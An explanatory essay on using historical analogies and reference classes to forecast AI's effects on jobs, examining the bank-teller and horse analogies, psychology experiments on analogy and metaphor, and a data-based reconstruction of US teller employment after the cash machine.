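# Historical analogies in AI forecasting and the choice of reference classes

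## What does a historical analogy claim when it is used to forecast AI?

A historical analogy uses the outcome of a past episode to predict the outcome of one that is unfinished. People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) often point to what cash machines did to bank tellers, spreadsheets to accountants, tractors to horses, or computers to chess. Other forecasters distrust single cases, so they collect many and calculate how often a given outcome followed. Both methods require someone to choose the past cases, and that choice can determine the forecast.

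One forecasting question is whether AI will reduce employment in an occupation, such as customer service. A common reassurance comes from banking. In *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*, US Vice President Vance (2025) recalled that many people in the 1970s feared the cash machine would replace bank tellers, and said that the machine had instead made tellers more productive. He saw "too much fear that AI will simply replace jobs".

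A much bleaker analogy compares human workers to horses. The economist Wassily Leontief made the comparison in 1983, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee took it up in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* In a passage reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, they write that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways and the telegraph took over some of the animals' work. Then the internal combustion engine spread, and the number of horses fell from about twenty million in 1915 to four and a half million by 1959, according to the magazine Commonweal.

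Applied to customer service agents, the teller story implies that their numbers will hold up, while the horse story implies that most of them will be out of work within a few decades. Waller (2025), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said economists and technologists tend to split in much the same way, between those who expect new technology to destroy jobs and those who expect a leap in growth. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a survey of 55 analogies for AI, lists both "labor enhancer" and "labor substitute".

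Tellers survived the cash machine for decades, while horses lost their work. Either the two stories apply to different occupations or decades, or one of them doesn't apply to AI. To find out which, it helps to be exact about what a forecaster claims by using an analogy.

### The parts of an analogy

A forecasting analogy uses a past episode, the source case, to predict a future event, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of the argument: the source resembles the target in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target also has that feature or one like it. The conclusion is never certain, and how well it is supported depends on factors this form omits.

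In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse described an analogy as a table with two columns, one for each case. Relations across the table are similarities and differences between the cases. Relations down a column connect the features of one case with each other, and the most important of these are causal. The encyclopedia's example is an argument by the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid for life on other planets. Like the Earth, Mars orbits the sun, turns on an axis and has a moon (Mars has two), so perhaps it has inhabitants. Reid lists several relations across the table but almost none down it. For example, he gives no reason to think that a moon has much to do with life.

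The entries fall into known similarities, known differences, and features of the source that nobody has yet been able to compare with the target. John Maynard Keynes called these the positive, negative and neutral analogy in 1921. A forecast always belongs to the neutral group, because the outcome in the target has not happened yet. Here are the two stories about work, sorted this way.

| | Tellers and the cash machine | Horses and the engine |
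|---|---|---|
| Known similarities to AI | A machine does routine work that staff used to do for customers | A machine does existing work more efficiently |
| Known differences | The cash machine did a few fixed tasks, while AI systems do many | Horses could only pull and carry, while people can retrain |
| Not yet known | Whether cheaper service will bring in enough extra business to keep the staff employed | Whether enough work will remain that people do at a competitive cost |
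| Forecast | Employment holds up | Employment collapses |

Counting the entries is not enough to judge an analogy, because a similarity can be real and still have no bearing on the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. He pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but it doesn't follow that congruent line segments do.

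Hesse therefore required that the shared features be causally connected, in the source, to the feature being predicted. She also required that no essential property or cause in the source be found missing from the target. Physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid, and on Hesse's view the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. By the same test, if bank tellers kept their jobs because cash machines made branches cheaper to run and banks opened more branches, their story is a poor guide to any business that would not expand when its costs fell, even if its machines closely resemble cash machines.

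Both conditions have critics. The encyclopedia objects that the causal condition is too strict, and cites Benjamin Franklin, who in 1749 listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and guessed that metal points would attract lightning too. Franklin knew of no cause that linked the twelve properties to this attraction, yet his guess was reasonable. But he then called for an experiment to test it. A government that must decide this year how to prepare for the labour market of 2035 cannot run such an experiment, which seems a good reason to hold AI forecasts to the causal condition.

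The encyclopedia also says that an analogy can either give a conclusion some probability or only show that an idea deserves investigation. Taken alone, the teller and horse stories only show that stable employment and collapse both deserve serious consideration, without establishing how probable either is.

### Which cases come to mind

People mostly don't think first of cases with the right causes, even if causes are what make an analogy sound. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, gave thirty students 32 short stories to read. About a week later, they read 18 new stories and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind.

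In one of the originals, a hunter shoots at a hawk named Karla and misses because his arrows have no feathers. Karla gives him some of her own, and he gratefully promises never to shoot at a hawk again. One of the later stories has similar characters, an eagle and a sportsman, but a different plot. The eagle gives away her feathers first and is then killed by a bolt fitted with them. Another later story has new characters but keeps the chain of cause and effect from Karla's story. A small country survives a badly aimed missile attack, sells its neighbour the computers it wanted, and receives a promise of peace.

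Students recalled the original story 78 percent of the time when they read one with similar characters and a different plot, but only 44 percent of the time when the plot was the same and the characters were different. Yet when they rated, from one to five, how far one story would let them draw conclusions about the other, they gave shared plots 4.40 and shared characters 2.80. The students therefore mostly failed to recall the matches they themselves thought best. The instructions had warned against superficial resemblance, which may have biased these ratings, but when Gentner and colleagues dropped the warning in a later experiment, participants still rated matches with shared structure as sounder.

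Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reviews a dispute over whether memory tests with invented stories tell us much about real arguments, including a finding that people produce many more analogies when they are trying to persuade someone. Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino addressed this question in 2015 with films that their participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants had to argue persuasively about a situation that paralleled a film, and 70 percent used the film when the situation also looked like it, compared with 30 percent when it did not. Gentner adds two mitigating facts: experts are better at retrieving cases by structure alone, and in ordinary life things that look alike often work alike.

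Surface resemblance can suggest a misleading analogy for AI. A chatbot resembles a cash machine because customers deal with it instead of a clerk, so it would bring bank tellers to mind whether or not the causes match. Leontief's comparison of workers to horses has no such surface resemblance. Most economists dismissed it at the time, according to Commonweal, which replies that the argument needed machine learning to resemble the engine, not people to resemble horses. That reply is only half right, because people and horses differ in how many other kinds of work they can learn, and this affects what happens to them when a machine takes over the work they do now.

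Shared structure is not enough either, because one also has to know whether a shared feature makes the conclusion more or less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which some have taken as evidence that Mars could support life. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but cold hinders life, so the ancient planet was the better candidate.

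### One case or many

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The estimates clustered around two years. Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that he then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox, who had just written down an estimate close to everyone else's, said that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years. The book took another eight years, and nobody ever used it.

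The first estimates came from what Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later named the inside view, a forecast made from the details and causes of the case at hand. Fox's second answer was an outside view, a forecast made from the outcomes of similar past cases. The other textbook teams were the reference class, a set of past cases chosen by a stated rule and used to estimate the outcome of a new case. The 40 percent was a base rate, the frequency of an outcome within the class. People now use "outside view" more loosely, as noted on the forum LessWrong, but only an outside view in the narrow sense provides a base rate.

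Kahneman treats the base rate as a starting point. Someone guessing the height of a woman in New York should begin with the average for women in the city, then raise the guess after learning that her son plays centre for his school basketball team. Kahneman concedes that the accuracy of Fox's forecast was surely a fluke, so the argument for the outside view has to rest on more than that case. Part of the argument, from Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), is that people strongly tend to see their own problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Those who call AI unprecedented may be right, but people also see more ordinary projects, such as writing a textbook, as unique.

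A forecaster might list every machine that took over a routine office task between 1950 and 2000, find twenty, and see that employment in the affected occupation fell within two decades in twelve of them. With these invented numbers, the base rate is 12/20, or 60 percent. A single analogy, such as the teller story, amounts to a reference class with one member, so its base rate can only be 0 or 100 percent. Nobody stated a rule for choosing the teller story, and whoever tells it knew the outcome beforehand.

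*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) found that, for private-equity investments, a reference class of analogies did better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. In a second test, on film revenues, a method that also took into account how similar each past case was to the new one made better forecasts than regression models. Technologies that change the nature of work are much rarer than investments or films and take longer to play out, so the results support the method but don't guarantee that it works for forecasting AI. Choosing a class is also difficult, because any event belongs to many classes that can give different probabilities, and careful forecasters disagree about which one to use.

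### Tasks, jobs and occupations

Arguments about AI and work often go wrong by confusing the tasks, jobs and occupations that a machine might replace. A task is a piece of work, such as counting cash. A job is a bundle of tasks done by one person. The teller at a particular branch, for example, may count cash, open accounts and deal with complaints. An occupation is a category of similar jobs, such as bank teller. A machine is a substitute for a kind of labour if it lowers demand for that labour, and a complement if it raises demand.

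The same technology can substitute for some workers and complement others. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, writes that mobile banking reduced the employment of tellers and created work for cybersecurity analysts. A machine can also take over a task without shrinking the occupation. On Schickling's account, the cash machine did this until about 2010, when customers with phones stopped needing the branch. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, likewise argues that replacing labour takes much more than automating tasks.

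Vance slips between these levels in his speech. He starts with the fear that tellers would disappear, and answers it with the claim that more people now work "in customer service in the financial sector". That much wider group could grow even if every teller job disappeared.

### Four questions for each case

1. **What happened, according to the best data?** The answer has to concern the same occupation from beginning to end, which in Vance's version it does not.
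2. **What caused it?** A machine and a change in employment may arrive together for other reasons, such as a new law or a growing population.
3. **Does AI share that cause?** This is Hesse's test. A shared cause counts for a great deal even where the cases look nothing alike, and a missing one can sink the analogy.
4. **Which forecast follows, over what period?** Schickling draws two lessons from tellers alone: AI today resembles the cash machine, which left most of them in work, and something more like mobile banking may come later. Horses need a date just as badly. An observer in 1900 who looked up their numbers would have found sixty years of growth.

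## How much do analogies change what people predict?

The claim that analogies matter for AI can mean that they are common, that they change what the public believes, or that they change what experts forecast. The first is easy to show. Experiments provide decent evidence that an analogy can shift a reader's opinion, though usually not by much. There is much less evidence about experts, and most of it comes from foreign policy.

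### Analogies in AI policy

Matthijs Maas sorted the 55 analogies he collected in the Institute for Law & AI review by subject. Some describe what AI is, such as a brain or an alien. Others describe how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. Most are not forecasting analogies. "The new electricity" refers to a past episode with a known outcome, but "black box" and "stochastic parrot" do not. Maas did not count how often people use each analogy, so the list is better evidence of how varied the analogies are than of how common each one is.

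Maas argues that analogies have an influence at five stages: when people invent and fund a technology, when scholars study its effects, when governments decide which problems deserve attention, when they choose between policies, and when legislators and courts settle the law. In the early 2000s, the phrase "computer on wheels" reportedly helped keep engineers and investors interested in electric cars after General Motors had cancelled its electric car. Early debates about nanotechnology drew comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms. In court, plaintiffs suing the makers of image generators have called the models "sophisticated collage tools", which implies that the models store copies of the pictures. People on the other side compare a model to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which implies fair use or no copyright question.

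The lawsuits also show why such examples can't establish much about how analogies influence beliefs. A lawyer for the plaintiffs would pick the collage comparison whatever he or she believed about the technology. To measure an analogy's effect on people's beliefs, a researcher has to control who hears it.

### Experiments on football, crime and war

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), Thomas Gilovich tested whether irrelevant similarities affect people's judgments. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented college players. They gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. He also asked 42 political science students how to resolve an invented international crisis, and irrelevant similarities to past events influenced what they recommended. The samples were small,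 but coaches and sportswriters know football well, so ignorance of the subject doesn't explain their ratings.

The best-known experiments of this kind used metaphors. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same crime statistics in both versions. Readers of the beast version leaned towards catching and jailing criminals, while readers of the virus version leaned towards reducing poverty and improving education. In a second experiment, with 347 people online, changing only the word "beast" to "virus" still produced a difference.

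Thibodeau and Boroditsky report that one metaphor could produce a larger gap in opinion than the existing gap between Democrats and Republicans. When they asked people which part of the text had influenced them most, hardly anyone named the metaphor, and people pointed to the statistics instead. Maas notes in the Institute for Law & AI review that most people who read the virus metaphor still favored law-and-order measures, although the majority was smaller.

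The position of the metaphor mattered too. People asked to choose one aspect of the problem to investigate tended to pick one that fitted the metaphor when it came in the first sentence, but not when it came in the last. This suggests that a metaphor works by shaping how people read whatever comes next. If historical analogies work the same way, the first one someone hears about AI and jobs may influence them more than later ones do.

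Attempts to replicate the crime result have had mixed results. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments and found that reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever metaphor the text used. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied with two new experiments, which showed that opinion about crime had shifted since their first studies but that the metaphors still influenced it. Christmann and Göhring (2016) reproduced Thibodeau and Boroditsky's main effect in German. The effect is probably real, but it seems to depend on careful choice of materials. That is a reason to doubt that any single metaphor dominates opinion about AI, where people hear many competing ones.

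Deciding what to do about crime is also different from predicting what will happen. Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) tested predictions directly in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*. In two of their four studies, participants read a text that blamed the Second World War on either the harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 or the appeasement of Hitler at Munich in 1938. They then read an invented newspaper article that described US policy towards Iran's nuclear programme as either uncompromising or conciliatory, and estimated how likely Iran was to use the programme for weapons or for energy. If people forecast by analogy, a conciliatory policy should look more dangerous to those who have just read about Munich.

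On average, historical analogies did not change predictions among 132 mostly Belgian students or 392 British adults. The expected pattern tended to appear only in people who knew little about the Iranian negotiations. Those who knew more mostly disregarded the analogy's lesson, and in the British study, well-informed readers of the Munich text made predictions contrary to it.

A third study, with 361 people, varied only the stated effect of one past event. Some participants read that American air strikes on Al Qaeda in 1998 had provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001, and others read that the strikes had prevented something worse. The first version made people less confident that a current Italian campaign against the Islamic State would succeed, but it did not significantly change their estimates of the likelihood of a terrorist attack in Italy.

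Across all four studies, Ghilani and colleagues estimated an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations, and 0.24 for people whose knowledge was one standard deviation below the mean. A shift of 0.08 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 53rd percentile, and 0.24 to about the 59th. These effects are small, considering that the participants had read the lesson only minutes before.

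Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) found larger effects in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*. They gave 4,444 Americans accounts of invented crises set in 2030, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In some versions the president defended the chosen response with a historical analogy, and in others the president gave no reason. The analogy raised the share of people who thought the president had picked the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points, and the share who expected success by 7.8 points.

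But any decent reason might be more persuasive than none. To test this, Blair and colleagues added two conditions in the last of their three experiments, one in which the president cited the advice of government experts and one in which he cited a gut feeling. The analogy was more persuasive than the gut feeling and not detectably different from the expert advice. So the 7.4 points mostly reflect the effect of offering a sensible-sounding argument, with little sign that history adds to it.

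### How far beliefs about automation move

Researchers who study beliefs about AI and work have mostly given people statistics, expert predictions or political statements rather than a past case to reason from. Their experiments do not test analogies, but they show how far a short message can change people's views on this subject.

Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) surveyed full-time workers in the United States and Japan for *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper. They told some workers that a well-known study had estimated that generative AI could replace 14 percent of current jobs, and told others 47 percent. The underlying studies had estimated how many jobs were exposed to automation, which is a weaker claim. The workers gave their own forecasts before and after being told the figure. The analysis covered 2,399 American and 1,726 Japanese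 workers and excluded anyone who answered 0 or 100 percent.

Forty-six percent of the Americans and 59 percent of the Japanese did not change their forecast of the share of jobs replaced in ten years' time. The regression estimates imply that two workers with the same initial belief, one told 14 percent and the other 47, would end up a little over two points apart in the United States and between three and four points apart in Japan, a small response to a 33-point difference. For forecasts one year ahead, the gap would be one point or less. Aoki and colleagues suggest that people rely on experts more when they are less certain themselves, as they are about the distant future. They also suggest that people may have taken the undated figures as long-term estimates.

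*The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) reports a survey of 5,147 people in the United States and Germany in early 2019, well before ChatGPT. More than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment. One randomly chosen group read that such technology does not necessarily reduce employment and that hours worked had stayed the same as its use grew, a finding from a study of industrial robots in 17 advanced economies. This lowered worry about overall unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations compared with a group that read nothing, mainly among people who had been pessimistic about technology.

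This experiment is the closest of these to the teller story, since it also uses past employment to reassure people. But Arntz and colleagues gave people a statistical result from many countries, not an example of a particular occupation, so their experiment can't show whether a vivid single case would have influenced people more.

The largest effect comes from *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025), which showed about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain one of three videos, each around two minutes long. Compared with a neutral video about AI companies, a video about AI displacing workers reduced managers' intention to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. It also reduced their staffing plans by 0.2 standard deviations, so managers wanted less AI and fewer staff, rather than AI in place of staff. A video about AI's productivity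 benefits made no significant difference on average.

These are intentions, not forecasts, and a manager may turn against AI for ethical reasons without changing any prediction. But Merritt and colleagues explain the contrast between the videos by suggesting that the managers learned little new from the one on productivity. Most already thought well of AI, and only 13 percent expected it to displace labour.

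The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang had less success in changing people's views, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth group read no date. The dates had little effect on when people expected jobs to be lost or which policies they supported, and Menon and Zhang call beliefs about automation "stubborn". Only the 2060 version significantly increased worry about losing a job, perhaps because people found the earlier dates hard to believe.

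Political rhetoric can change people's views somewhat more, at least on policy. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested invented political statements about AI and automation in a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

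A message seems to move people most when it is believable and contradicts what they already think. Good news about employment reassured pessimists, and bad news about displacement alarmed optimistic managers. If analogies work the same way, the teller story should mainly affect people who fear for their jobs, and the horse story should mainly affect people who don't.

That remains a guess, because none of these researchers told people about bank tellers or horses and then asked them to forecast what AI would do to employment. A good test would need one group that hears the story, another that hears the same conclusion backed by statistics or expert opinion, and a third that hears neither. Without the second group, researchers couldn't tell whether the story itself or just its conclusion had changed people's minds.

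### Do experts reason from analogies or argue with them?

Governments and companies rely on specialists for forecasts about AI, not on the beliefs of the general public. The studies by Ghilani and colleagues suggest that knowledge of a subject protects people from a stray analogy, though Gilovich's study of coaches suggests that it doesn't always. But in both cases the researcher supplied the comparison. Experts normally choose their own, so they may make up their minds first and look for a precedent afterwards.

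Political scientists have argued about this for decades, mainly over the Vietnam War. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) examined the American decisions of 1965 and the comparisons officials drew with Munich, the Korean War and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954. He argues that leaders use analogies to process information and reach decisions as well as to justify their policies, and that this helps explain what the United States did.

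Sceptics reply that officials had already settled on a policy because of power politics or domestic pressure, and used history only as rhetoric. This objection has some force, because Dien Bien Phu was a warning about Vietnam itself, yet it had less influence than Korea and Munich. Officials preferred the comparisons that favoured fighting, perhaps because they already wanted to fight.

Khong's argument is stronger on how the United States fought. Determination to stand firm could explain why the government went to war, but not why it chose to escalate gradually. The memory of Korea explains that choice, since China had entered that war as American troops approached its border. An analogy can therefore shape a decision even if people accept it partly because it suits them.

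By contrast, *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process* (Taylor and Rourke, 1995) found evidence against the view that analogies shape policy choices. It examined how members of Congress used Munich and Vietnam when deciding on policy towards Iraq in the Gulf crisis of 1991. Both studies may be right, because members of Congress have to defend their votes in public, while a president's advisers also have to work out among themselves what is likely to happen. This explanation would fit the link between analogies and persuasion in Gentner's review, and would mean we can learn little about how a politician arrived at a forecast from his or her use of the teller story.

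No equivalent of Khong's study exists for AI experts. The closest is *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), which examines the arguments of people who expect AI to transform society and of people who doubt it. It concludes that the two camps disagree less about technical facts than about how technology develops over long periods. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, for instance, treats the exponential improvement of computer chips as a pattern for technology in general. The historian Henry Adams reasoned similarly from the growth of coal extraction, predicting in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

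Published arguments can show that a view of history and a forecast go together, but not which came first. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, whom Fisher and Severini cite, attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and says he worries about extinction because he is "mildly depressed". If he is right, many experts would keep their forecasts even without their favourite precedent.

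Forecasters can check how much an analogy affects their prediction by asking what they would predict if the past case had turned out the other way. An economist who would expect stable employment even if cash machines had wiped out bank tellers in the 1980s isn't really basing the forecast on tellers. The forecast may still be right, and a case picked for convenience may still be a good guide to AI. Whether the teller case is a good guide depends on what happened to the tellers and why.

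## What happened to bank tellers after the cash machine?

The United States had about as many bank tellers in 2002 as in 1985, although the number of cash machines had grown about sixfold. Teller employment then rose to a peak around 2007 and has since fallen by more than 40 percent. People who cite bank tellers to reassure workers usually leave out this decline. They also tend to credit the cash machine with growth that came before it or had other causes.

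### How the story spread

The first American cash machine opened at a Chemical Bank branch on Long Island in 1969, according to the blog Conversable Economist. Club Troppo's *ATMs and unemployment* (2011) quotes a government analyst, Carol Boyd Leon, who wrote in 1982 that the machines had lengthened banking hours without eliminating jobs.

In an interview on 14 June 2011, President Barack Obama said that many businesses had learned to manage with far fewer workers, and gave banks as an example: "you use an ATM, you don't go to a bank teller". ATM Marketplace, which covers the cash machine industry, replied that the number of tellers had risen from 453,150 in 1999 to 556,320 in 2010. Techdirt's *Luddites Are Almost Always Wrong* made the same point with older figures, 485,000 in 1985 and 527,000 in 2002, which Charles Fishman had published in the magazine Fast Company in 2004.

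Both pairs omit 2007, when there were about 608,000 tellers. By the time Obama spoke, about a tenth of those jobs had disappeared, so his critics were wrong to think the number was still rising. The banking crisis is an obvious alternative to cash machines as an explanation for the decline.

James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, supplied the explanation that made the story famous. He wrote in Slate (2013) that cash machines let a branch operate with fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper, so banks opened many more. In *Toil and Technology*, Bessen (2015) claimed only that teller jobs "did not decrease" as the machines spread.

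Others made the claim stronger. Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015) said that the cash machine had increased the number of tellers. In a 2016 talk, the economist David Autor said the number had doubled since 1970, from about a quarter of a million to half a million. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also argued that teller jobs had grown despite the machines, according to *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School. Vance then told the columnist Ross Douthat that there are more tellers today than when the cash machine was invented. In August 2026 the commentator Stephen Moore still drew the same lesson in Creators' *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI*.

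### One series from several counts

No single survey covers tellers from 1970 to 2025, so a complete series has to combine several. The census counted 265,000 tellers in 1970 and 476,000 in 1980. American Banker's *Tellers Are Moving Out of Their Cage* reports an American Bankers Association count of 443,000 at the end of 1995, 12 percent fewer than a decade earlier. That implies about 503,000 in 1985, close to the 500,000 usually attributed to Bessen.

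From 1999, the series can use a government survey of employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* gives 526,750 tellers, evidently the source of the story's 527,000. The same survey gives 607,960 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*, 544,150 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* and 340,820 in 2023. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* gives 472,000 for 2018, and the Bureau puts the number of jobs in 2025 at 339,200.

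Oks uses a different measure. His figures of 332,000 tellers in 2010 and 164,000 in 2022 match FRED's *Employed full time* series, which comes from a household survey and counts only full-time employees.

| Year | All tellers | Full-time employees only | Origin of the count of all tellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 265,000 | | Census |
| 1980 | 476,000 | | Census |
| 1985 | about 500,000 | | Bankers' association, calculated |
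| 1995 | 443,000 | | Bankers' association |
| 1999 | 453,000 | | Employer survey |
| 2002 | 527,000 | 279,000 | Employer survey |
| 2007 | 608,000 | 342,000 | Employer survey |
| 2010 | 556,000 | 332,000 | Employer survey |
| 2018 | 472,000 | 240,000 | Brookings |
| 2023 | 341,000 | 163,000 | Employer survey |
| 2025 | 339,000 | 183,000 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

Part-time work explains some of the gap between the columns. According to Edinformatics, there were 558,000 tellers in 2004, and about three in ten worked part-time. That would leave some 390,000 full-time tellers, but the household survey found only 301,000, so the two surveys must also differ in whom they count as a teller. The choice of figures also affects the size of the fall, which is 51 percent between 2010 and 2022 in Oks's figures and 39 percent between 2010 and 2023 in the count of all tellers.

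The choice of comparison year also matters for Vance's claim that there are more tellers now than when the cash machine was created. Oks replies that there are far fewer, which is right if the comparison is with 1985 or 2007. But the machine dates from 1969, and the recent figure of 339,000 tellers is higher than the 265,000 of 1970. Data USA gives a lower recent figure, 248,195 in 2024, which would put tellers slightly below their 1970 level. Vance's statement may be literally true, but only because he compares today with a time when the occupation was still small.

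That early growth also undermines the version of the story in which the number of tellers doubled. The census counted 67,000 tellers in 1950 and 139,000 in 1960, so their number was roughly doubling every decade before the machine existed. *Occupational winners and losers* (Leon, 1982) reports a rise from 288,000 in 1972 to 531,000 in 1980, when cash machines were still uncommon. The growth stopped in the 1980s, as the machines were becoming common. A forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would have concluded that something had eliminated many teller jobs.

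The famous rise from 1985 to 2002 is also small compared with the uncertainty in the data. The rise was 27,000 or 42,000 jobs, depending on the starting figure, while the census and Leon's household survey differ by 55,000 for 1980. Total US employment grew by more than a quarter between 1985 and 2002, so tellers became a smaller share of the workforce even if the larger estimate is right.

### Fewer tellers per branch, more branches

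Bessen's explanation rests on two figures. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers needed to run a branch in the average urban market fell from 20 to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Multiplying them gives the combined effect:

13/20 × 1.43 = 0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93

The two figures imply that the number of urban tellers fell by 7 percent. Branches would have had to increase by 54 percent to keep that number level. The calculation is consistent with Bessen's claim that most of the jobs survived, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the machine created jobs on balance. If total teller employment rose, the increase must have come from somewhere else, such as smaller towns, or from errors in the counts.

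Cheaper branches explain only part of the 43 percent. For much of the twentieth century, state laws limited how many branches a bank could open and where. Conversable Economist notes that many states relaxed these rules in the 1980s and 1990s, and in 1994 Congress removed most of the remaining barriers to opening branches across state lines. Bessen partly agrees. In a passage quoted in the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*, he says banks wanted more branches partly because of deregulation and partly for marketing reasons, and could afford them because of the machines.

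Deregulation and cash machines probably reinforced each other, since permission to open a branch is worth more when branches are cheap. This makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to the growth in branches, and Bessen's national figures can't separate the two causes. But states changed their laws at different times, so one could compare branch growth in states that had similar numbers of machines but different laws.

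Another problem is that the number of tellers fell for part of the period between 1985 and 2002. *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?* (Craig, 1997) reports that cash machine transactions rose from 3.5 billion in 1985 to 10 billion in 1995. Over that decade, the bankers' association recorded a 12 percent fall in tellers. Craig, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that total bank employment peaked in 1989 and had dropped more than 6 percent by 1996. He attributed the drop to technology, mostly because he had ruled out other explanations. Demand for banking was growing, and mergers reduced employment at the banks involved by only 1 to 2 percent once he held other factors constant.

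Bessen attributes the same fall to the savings and loan crisis, a wave of failures among American lenders. Teresa Morisi, writing in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' journal in 1996, blamed bank failures and mergers and thought cash machines might have contributed. Craig's argument is the most careful of the three, but it covers all bank workers, including people whose work was taken over by cheque scanners and bookkeeping software. The number of tellers also began to rise again soon after the fall, although the machines stayed. Cash machines probably reduced the need for tellers throughout, and the growth of branches hid this in some years but not in others.

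### When does cheaper service raise employment?

Economists can state the condition for Bessen's mechanism exactly. Suppose a machine cuts the teller time needed for each unit of banking service by 1 percent, and tellers' wages make up a share *S* of the cost. The cost then falls by *S* percent, and so does the price if competition forces banks to pass on the whole saving.

How much more customers buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Here they buy ε × *S* percent more. Each unit needs 1 percent less labour, so employment changes by about

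ε × *S* − 1 percent

and it rises only if ε is greater than 1/*S*. If wages are the whole cost, an elasticity above 1 is enough. If they are 30 percent of it, the elasticity has to exceed 3.3, which is a lot to ask of most products. It may seem that an occupation is safer when it accounts for little of a product's cost, but in this respect the opposite is true, because automating it barely lowers the price and so attracts few new customers.

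This simple version assumes that firms use tellers and other staff in fixed proportions. Bessen (2015), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, drops that assumption. When a machine makes tellers more productive, a bank may also give them work that other employees used to do. Bessen measures how readily firms do this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, and his condition for employment to rise can be written as

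(1 − *S*) × σ + *S* × ε > 1

where *S* is now the occupation's share of the wage bill. In words, the average of the two elasticities, weighted by that share, has to exceed 1. Something like this did happen in banks. Bessen describes tellers becoming part of a "relationship banking team" that sold financial services, while handling cash became less important.

His branch figures allow a rough check on the simpler condition. On a logarithmic scale, which suits changes this large, urban branches grew by 0.83 percent for every 1 percent fall in tellers per branch. That 0.83 corresponds to ε × *S*, which had to be above 1 for employment to rise. This figure assumes that every new branch opened because tellers had become cheaper to use. If deregulation accounts for half the growth, it drops to about 0.4. The cost of the cash machines also offsets some of the saving on tellers.

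Another reason not to expect the mechanism to last is that banks opened branches to compete for market share. A new branch can take customers from a rival without people wanting more banking, and at some point there are enough branches. The Bureau of Labor Statistics noted in its projections from 2010 that some areas already had an abundance of banks.

Bessen also tested his model on 317 American occupations between 1980 and 2013. At an average level of computer use, employment in an occupation grew about 0.9 percent a year faster. But an occupation grew more slowly when *other* workers in its industry used computers. The two effects almost cancelled out, leaving a net effect on total employment of −0.07 percent a year. A forecaster who looked only at the occupations that used computers would miss the offsetting losses in other occupations in the same industry.

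### Was it the iPhone?

In March 2026 Oks argued that the iPhone caused the later fall in teller jobs because it let customers do without the branch, while the cash machine had only taken over tasks inside it. Years earlier, Bessen had made a similar distinction between automating a task and making a product obsolete, as the car did to the carriage.

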